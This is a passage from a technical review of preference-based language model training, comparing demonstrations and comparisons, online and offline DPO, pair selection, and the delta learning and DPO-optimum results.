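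A single score can also hide disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested reward models on examples where several people had judged the same pair of answers, and found that the models scored the two answers about as far apart when the judges were split as when they agreed. Collecting more pairwise comparisons won't necessarily help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal which types of rater a mixed group contains, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but its training loss split them into pairs.

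Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which goal each comparison was based on. The range was wide where the two goals conflicted. Scoring each answer by the lower part of its range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that exploit this conflict to get around a chatbot's safety training.

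## How many demonstrations first, and whether to sample new responses

Demonstrations and comparisons come out of the same budget, so developers have to decide how many of each to collect. They also choose whether to train on a fixed set of answers or keep sampling new ones from the model as it changes. Both decisions affect how much comparisons seem to add.

### Dividing a budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide training data between demonstrations and comparisons, using more than 1,000 training runs. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully, following exact constraints and solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems. For each task they set budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They used all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget for SFT on demonstrations,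 then used the rest for DPO on comparisons. Within each task, both kinds of data came from the same type of source, either people or language models.

Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, results generally improved as the share of comparisons grew, as long as some SFT remained. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. KTO produced a similar pattern to DPO. In mathematics, even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone.

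These budgets count a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive, but their costs usually differ. For the mathematics data, GPT-4o wrote demonstrations for $0.0023 each and judged answers for $0.0011 per comparison, at February 2025 prices. For human work, the researchers cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They recalculated their results for cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending mainly on SFT made sense only with a small budget, or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. Training itself cost little, since 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75.

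Each run trained and tested a model on one task, so the experiment provides little evidence about task diversity. A general assistant may need many more demonstrations than these models did, just to cover more kinds of requests.

### Why DPO needs some demonstrations first

When Raghavendra and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller models hardly improved on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following constraints, but improved only modestly in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

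The researchers trace the failure to the format of the answers. The training data solved each problem in numbered steps and put the final number on a line of its own, whereas the base model often replied with a bare answer, even when its instructions asked for steps. One test problem asks for the price of some boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels, one at $33 and the other at twice as much. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave these answers:

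| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| SFT on 1,000 demonstrations | Correct format, but subtracts the $5 and gives $94 |
| DPO on 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that set up the problem wrongly, then repeat one line without reaching an answer |
| SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, then DPO on 9,000 comparisons | Correct format and the correct answer, $104 |

The lengths of 50 test answers are consistent with this. Solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters, while the base model's answers averaged 289. After DPO alone, answers averaged 568 characters and often rambled. After SFT and then DPO, they averaged 446.

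DPO's objective helps explain why a little SFT matters so much. DPO reweights the answers that the reference model already gives, so numbered steps tend to stay rare if that model almost never writes them. SFT raises their probability directly, and the tuned model then serves as the reference model for DPO. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the pull towards the reference model and, as this explanation predicts, improved the mathematics results of DPO without SFT. The improvement was slight, so that pull is probably not the only reason DPO does worse without SFT.

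The pairs themselves may be another reason. The researchers sampled the answers from a Llama model they had already tuned on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations, so both answers in many pairs probably used the numbered format. DPO gives little direct training in a feature that both answers share, whereas SFT teaches it with every example.

Whether a model needs SFT first also depends on the loss. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback's comparisons, with and without SFT first. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions on which GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. Without SFT, DPO and IPO did poorly, while KTO and CPO did about as well as with it. CPO's result is easy to explain, because its loss includes an SFT term that treats the chosen answer as a demonstration. KTO has no such term, and in the mathematics experiments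 by Raghavendra and colleagues it needed a little SFT, as DPO did. Skipping SFT may therefore be safer for chat than for tasks that require an unfamiliar format.

SFT also slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Saeidi and colleagues measured 62.3 to 63.1 for the four losses without SFT, 60.9 for SFT alone, and 59.1 to 59.9 for SFT followed by preference training.

Their SFT model had learned from 200,000 demonstrations, and it did best on MT-Bench after training on only 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 available comparisons. The two experiments had different starting points, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the advice to spend most of a budget on comparisons. A developer with a base model and no task data needs a few demonstrations and then gains more from comparisons, while a model already trained on many demonstrations may need few comparisons.

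### How far 1,000 demonstrations can go

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a well-known argument for relying on demonstrations alone. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts varied, but the answers had a consistent style.

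Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which formats to use with users.

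Those percentages include ties, so the workers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so its loss to LIMA can't show what human feedback would have added to LLaMA. The experiment did not include the natural control, LIMA with a further round of training on comparisons. Preferences had also already shaped the data. For Stack Exchange, the researchers picked high-scoring questions and used the top answer to each if its net score was at least 10.

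Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model suggest that the quality and variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 2,000 examples in each set, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow's uniform how-to questions, although the two sites differ in other ways. Adding more examples without more variety helped little.

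Later work supports part of this. In *Balancing the Budget*, SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, and LIMA used about 1,000. Above that, adding comparisons helped more than adding demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that gains from SFT follow a power law, which means that more demonstrations keep helping, but each further gain takes a much larger increase in data than the one before.

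### Demonstrations from a stronger model

Popular open models of 2023 were often trained on demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then on comparisons judged by GPT-4. When the second stage helped, the improvement could have come from the comparisons or from the use of a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) set out to separate these two effects in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

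They used the same prompts throughout, from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. First, they tuned several base models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as judge. This beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, often by more than 10 points of win rate. But SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well as the two-stage training or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the pairs, DPO added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

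The test should have favoured DPO, because the same model, with the same instructions, judged both the training pairs and the final answers. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in these models therefore arose because the demonstrations were weak and left room for improvement.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. A teacher tends to give answers around the 80th percentile of quality, and a student around the 40th. Imitation brings the student close to the teacher's level. Preference training on pairs of the student's own answers improves it less, because those pairs contain almost no answers as good as the teacher's. The toy problem explains only part of the real result, because every pair in the real experiment included one of the teacher's answers. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs contained excellent answers, but DPO still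 added little.

Another of their tests suggests that the base model limits the result. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% with pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the pairs changed each model's win rate by less than 3 points, while the gap between the models stayed at more than 20 points.

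The researchers warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People can often recognise a detailed, well-informed answer that they lack the time or knowledge to write, so their comparisons can teach a model to write better answers than their demonstrations would. A strong language model has less trouble writing such answers, and having it judge two answers can even cost more than having it write one, since it has to read both.

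Preference training can still help when the demonstrations are as strong as the preference data. In the mathematics task in *Balancing the Budget*, GPT-4o supplied both the demonstrations and the judgments, and the best split between the two still did modestly better than SFT alone. Olmo 3 also gained from DPO, even though its developers suspected that its earlier demonstrations were better than the chosen answers in the pairs.

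### Four demonstrations from one person

When the goal is to match one person's taste, a handful of demonstrations can also be turned into a large set of comparisons. DITTO, a method from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), does this by assuming that the user's own text is better than anything the model would write for the same prompt.

DITTO starts with brief SFT on the user's demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the demonstrations to its own answers. After some updates, the new version writes new answers and the process repeats. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with an answer from the current model, and 20% compare a demonstration with an answer from an earlier version. The remaining 10% prefer a later version's answer to an earlier one's, on the assumption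 that the model is improving.

In one study, 16 people each supplied four demonstrations for email-writing tasks and later compared answers without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT on the same demonstrations won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt won 51.6%. GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant had written and refined won 46.9%.

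To see how many comparisons it would take to match four demonstrations, one of the researchers labeled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B. When the pairs came from the original model, DPO on all 500 did not improve on DITTO, because neither answer was close to what this person wanted. When they came from a model already tuned on the demonstrations, DPO did better but would still have needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO. The test involved only one person, who also helped design the method, and it measured each win rate on only 20 pairs of outputs.

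The result favours demonstrations as a way for people to give feedback. It also favours comparisons as a way to train, since DITTO beat SFT on the same four demonstrations by 13 points without any further human judgments. However, the tuned models often refused to write programs, and Shaikh and colleagues could restore the models' coding ability only by switching off the extra parameters that DITTO had trained.

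### Why sampling new answers should not help

DITTO keeps sampling answers while it trains. When the researchers instead sampled all the rejected answers once at the start, DITTO's average win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Training on ordinary comparisons involves the same choice. Offline training, which is how DPO is usually run, uses a fixed set of answers. In online training, such as InstructGPT's PPO stage, the current policy writes new answers and a reward model or another judge scores them.

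Online training often works better, even when both methods start from the same human comparisons. This is puzzling because everything the reward model has learned about people's preferences comes from those comparisons, and processing data can't add information about its source (a result in information theory called the data processing inequality). The policy's new answers don't add human judgments either, because only the reward model scores them.

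Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made the puzzle precise with a proof. In the simplest case, there is no reference model, $\beta$ is 1, and an entropy term $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$ rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly those scores that equal some policy's log-probabilities. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Offline training looks for $\hat\pi$ directly. Online training first fits the reward model, which gives $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, and then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises:

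$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi\big)$$

This is largest when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi$, so the longer route leads to the same policy. A similar proof covers DPO with a reference model. Both proofs assume that training finds the exact optimum.

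### A controlled comparison on summaries

To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues removed as many differences between the methods as they could. They trained open models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons. The offline and online methods both used DPO with the same settings, so only the training pairs differed.

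For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO when both started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps, with GPT-4o as judge. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did. Neither experiment used additional human labels. With smaller fractions of the comparisons as training data, online DPO kept a lead of roughly 10 to 12 points.

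They then considered several explanations.

**New answers are more relevant.** Feedback on answers the policy is likely to write seems more useful than feedback on old ones, but the reward model's labels for these answers still come from the old comparisons. Relevance alone therefore doesn't explain how new answers would help.

**Offline training drifts further from the reference model.** Other researchers have shown that offline methods can fail to control this drift when the comparisons cover too few kinds of answer. The drift may contribute to the gap between the methods, but here the gap remained even though both used the same form of regularization. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

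The researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate barely rose. This is evidence against the hypothesis that extra samples help by making it easier for the algorithm to find a solution. Redundant data can sometimes have that effect, much as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier, but then more samples should have helped more.

Human comparisons often include answers from many models, and a reward model might make better use of that variety. But a round of online DPO improved the policy that offline DPO had produced even with a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote all the answers and GPT-4o chose the winners.

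**Reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.** The evidence supports this explanation. A DPO-trained policy's log-ratios also serve as scores, but they were less accurate than an ordinary reward model's scores on held-out comparisons and worse for picking the best of many new summaries. However, both models had the same starting point and the same data, so the difference still needs explaining.

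### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but walking the maze from any position requires knowing the right direction at every junction.

If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules, a reward model can learn a good rule for judging responses even when there are too few comparisons to teach a model to write them directly. Online training then searches only among policies that do well under a simple rule, while offline training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple standard of quality. On this account, online training benefits from a search narrowed by the reward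 model's tendency to learn simple rules, not from new information.

One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best summary as one of the same size. The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if writing became as simple as judging, or judging as complex as writing. They tested this in two ways:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, so that writing involved little planning. Online DPO then added at most about 1 point of win rate.
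- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. To apply this standard exactly, a judge must know the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement here, although a further pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve. If the reward model failed to learn ROUGE-L, it would give no useful feedback, and online training would stall. The hypothesis also implies the gap should close with enough comparisons, since these would eventually teach writing directly. The gap stayed about the same at every dataset size tested, which the researchers attribute to even the largest dataset being far too small.

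The experiments covered one task and one family of fairly small models, and the researchers do not claim to have ruled out the other explanations. They expect the advantage of online training to grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations or work by agents, but they did not test this.

If the explanation is right, it also helps make sense of the results on AI feedback. Human comparisons add something to human demonstrations because people judge answers more easily than they write them. When a language model can write excellent demonstrations, much of that advantage disappears.

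### Choosing which new answers to label

Online training produces far more answers than anyone needs to label. Active selection tries to choose the pairs of answers that would teach the model most. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random selection, using online DPO and the same number of labels for both.

Their active method first picks the prompts the policy is least certain about, measured by how improbable its own answers are on average. From these it picks the pairs whose responses differ most in DPO's implied score. The table shows results from training for harmlessness, averaged over three runs. The win rate is against the SFT model, and the change in accuracy is an average over standard benchmarks, in percentage points. Skywork is a strong reward model and DeBERTa a weak one.

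| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 72.7 | +0.2 | -0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
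| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6 | 72.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7 | 96.5 | -11.5 | -0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | -5.3 | -2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | -12.4 | -0.4 |

With the two stronger judges, random selection won at least as often as active selection in five of six cases and trailed by less than a point in the sixth. Each cycle of labeling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to be useful. They connect this with LIMA's hypothesis that tuning a strong base model mostly changes its style.

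Active selection did help prevent collapse. With DeBERTa as the reward model, some models trained on random pairs lost much of their general ability, while those trained on actively selected pairs mostly kept it. The researchers stress this benefit for Gemma 2B, which also lost accuracy with another reward model, Beaver. But Llama's losses with DeBERTa were nearly as large, so a weak reward model seems to matter as well as a fragile language model. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each setting had only three runs, and losses varied by around 15 points between runs.

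The study tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method's selection of pairs with a large difference in implied scores is questionable, because a large difference means that the policy already strongly favours one answer. Labelling such a pair is informative if the policy is wrong, but otherwise it mostly confirms what the policy has learned.

Researchers have reported better results with methods that look for uncertainty about the reward. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an online algorithm from Google DeepMind that updates the reward model and the policy as new choices arrive. The algorithm estimates how uncertain the reward model is and selects comparisons that would be more informative. With Gemma models, it used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The researchers expect,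 by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

The tenfold saving is measured against offline training, so it combines the benefits of sampling new answers and choosing among them. It also includes the effect of a small positive adjustment to every reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives more direct evidence about selection. Its method, DEPO, uses past comparisons to identify poorly explored kinds of answer and gives the policy a bonus for trying them. DEPO consistently outperformed strong baselines and used data more efficiently, which suggests that directing the search can help even where choosing among the policy's usual answers does not.

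## Which responses to pair

Whether developers sample new answers or reuse old ones, they have to decide which two to pair. For a demonstration, they would naturally use the best available answer. DPO instead trains a model on the difference between two answers, so a pair can improve the model even when both answers are worse than its own, as experiments since 2025 have shown. Their results conflict on how much the quality of the chosen answer matters, and on whether the same two models can safely write every pair.

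### Learning from worse answers

The cleanest evidence comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. The remaining chosen answers came from models weaker than the two Llama models the team then trained, either with SFT on those answers or with DPO on the pairs. The team averaged each trained model's scores on eight benchmarks.

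| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the larger model on the chosen answers as demonstrations lowered its score by almost 8 points, but using the same answers in comparisons raised it by 0.6. This small gain can't have come from imitating good examples.

In a second experiment, the researchers paired Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 50,000 prompts with answers from Llama 3.2 3B. They always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, so the 8B model was never trained on a chosen answer better than it could already write. SFT on its own answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.3. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The direction of the preference therefore mattered, although some labels must have been wrong,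 since the smaller model would sometimes have written the better answer.

Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two answers the "delta". They hypothesize that this difference can be enough to improve a model, even when imitating the chosen answer would make it worse.

### Preferring three headings to two

One test of the idea defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

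| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with two or three headings reduced the number of headings the model wrote towards those numbers. DPO on pairs with three headings preferred to two made it write far more than three, until nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the preference almost eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had little effect, so the change came from the difference in headings within each pair and not from DPO in general.

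The result also shows a danger of comparisons, which give the model a direction to move in but no stopping point. 81 headings are more than any reader wants, and a model can overshoot in the same way on features that are harder to count.

### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3's recipe, which relied on GPT-4o's scores and on answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more. They kept the same prompts and the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family write every rejected answer. They used no judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

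| Chosen over rejected | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | many models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's. Writing the answers took about 6% of the computation. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with it and 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

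Some of this improvement has a more ordinary explanation, which is that the chosen answers in mathematics came from a better model. Qwen 2.5 3B equals the Tülu model on average, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, where Tülu scored 31.2 before DPO and 42.6 afterwards. The result on AlpacaEval 2 is more surprising, because Tülu rose from 12.2 to 36.1 while Qwen scores only 17.8. Similarly, pairs from the two Llama models raised Tülu's score on GSM8K from 76.0 to 81.5, although the larger Llama model scores 75.7.

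Labeling pairs by model size worked about as well as labeling them with a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

The researchers also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the gap between the two answers' GPT-4o ratings grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the Tülu model's own, and little beyond that. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model helped more than SFT on answers from the 72B model, but the Tülu model had already learned from strong demonstrations, which may have left SFT little to add.

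Two of the 21 pairings made the trained model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and a 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, an effect called displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does more harm when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then discourages good behavior.

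### How weak teachers can help a stronger student

The same researchers proved a simple version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the total. The weights form a vector, and with the inputs they assume, the classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the correct one. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, the accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

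Two teachers label the data, and training makes the student prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. On average, this moves the student's arrow in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. The student improves at first if:

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. The term $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. The first part is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are bad. When there are many weights, $s$ is close to zero for most pairs of teachers, because unrelated directions are then almost perpendicular.

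Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.6 and 0.4. Their accuracies are about 80%, 70% and 63%. With $s = 0$, the expression equals $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves even though both teachers are worse. How much it improves depends on the teachers' errors. If the errors are unrelated, the student gains only about 0.1 points before it starts to learn them, and further training leaves it worse than it was at the start. If both teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the student's accuracy can reach 86%.

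This is a reason to take both answers from the same model family, whose models are likely to share many habits. The main risk is that any habit the two models don't share remains a difference between the answers, whether or not it is related to quality.

### Evidence that the chosen answer matters most

A month after the delta learning paper, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and collected five answers to each prompt, which they graded from best to worst with a reward model. They then varied one half of the pair while keeping the other fixed. These are their results on UltraFeedback's prompts:

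| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 62.1 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 61.4 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
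| Best over medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 62.5 |

On AlpacaEval, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer worse added at most 2.9. The rejected answer still made some difference, since training on "best over worst" pairs beat training on "best over high" pairs on all five tests.

Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the researchers built further datasets to separate these effects. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, whereas widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4.

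Much of this chat improvement didn't require comparisons. SFT on only the best answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.5 for DPO on "best over worst" pairs. DPO did better on the other four tests, by about 1 to 5 points.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point, and that chosen answers well below the model's own level help less. One of their results is harder to reconcile with the claim that the quality of the chosen answers sets a ceiling. They trained the same SFT model on pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval. The trained model scored 36.1, about the same as with the best dataset here. The prompts and the number of pairs differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

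Pan and colleagues also found that the source of the rejected answers can matter. When the chosen answers were good, using the trained model's own answers as the rejected ones in 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2 points. The AlpacaEval gain was larger than any effect they got from varying the rejected answers' quality.

### What DPO's best policy looks like

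Pan and colleagues support their argument with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of chosen answers that are $y$ and $\pi_l(y)$ the share of rejected answers that are $y$. They assume that the two answers in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the data then contain $a$ over $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and $b$ over $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the policy's margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies:

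$$\beta\,\rho(a) - \beta\,\rho(b) = \log \frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

As before, $\rho$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The equation holds for every pair of answers if:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it does require the chosen and rejected answers to be independent. That is a stronger requirement when a judge picks the winner, because a mediocre answer may win only when its rival is bad. Independence fits the size-based recipe much better, because one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one.

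The researchers conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen answers fundamentally limits DPO, and that it would be unreasonable to expect a policy much better than those answers. To test this with a small example, suppose every answer to a prompt is excellent, adequate or poor, and $\beta$ is 1.

| | Excellent | Adequate | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
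| Chosen answers | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rejected answers | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 5.00 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Policy after DPO | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Excellent answers make up 10% of the chosen answers, the same share as in the reference model's output, so SFT on the chosen answers would leave that share unchanged. DPO raises it to 34% because excellent answers are five times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. The trained policy's answers are then better than the chosen answers, as the delta learning experiments suggest.

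Pan and colleagues illustrate their point with a special case in which $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers. Then $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two cancel, and the policy is exactly the chosen distribution. In the example, the policy's probabilities would be 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, so DPO would achieve no more than perfect imitation. But this follows from the choice of rejected answers and isn't a general limit on DPO.

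The rejected answers can also matter a great deal. If 8% of them changed from poor to excellent and the chosen answers stayed the same, excellent answers would fall from 34% to 9% of the policy's output. The researchers argue that rejected distributions can differ greatly without much effect if they differ only where chosen answers are rare. That doesn't hold here, because excellent answers are rare in both sets, so a small change in their share of the rejected answers greatly changes the ratio of their chosen share to their rejected share.

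A smaller $\beta$ makes these effects more extreme. With $\beta = 0.1$, excellent answers in the original example would get more than 99.9% of the probability. Real training stops long before it reaches such a solution, and a network can't adjust each answer's probability independently. The formula is therefore better for showing what the data reward than for predicting a trained model.

### When DPO resembles imitation

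Pan and colleagues also studied a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy writes each rejected answer. They show that for small $\beta$ this is close to SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. Near the start of training, when DPO weights all pairs about equally, the push against the rejected answers averages out to zero, leaving only the push towards the chosen answers. This happens because the policy wrote the rejected answers, and a model can't lower the probability of everything it writes, since probabilities add up to 1.

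Their results on UltraFeedback are consistent with this. This form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen answers, and the two methods differed by less than a point on the other four tests. DITTO, however, used mostly pairs of this kind and clearly beat SFT. The approximation requires the weights to stay nearly equal, and they may not when a model trains repeatedly on the same few demonstrations.

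### Answers that no pair contains

Another of their theorems states that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the comparisons. This can't hold for a real language model, because DPO would then have no effect on any prompt outside the training set, and none of these models could have improved on a benchmark.

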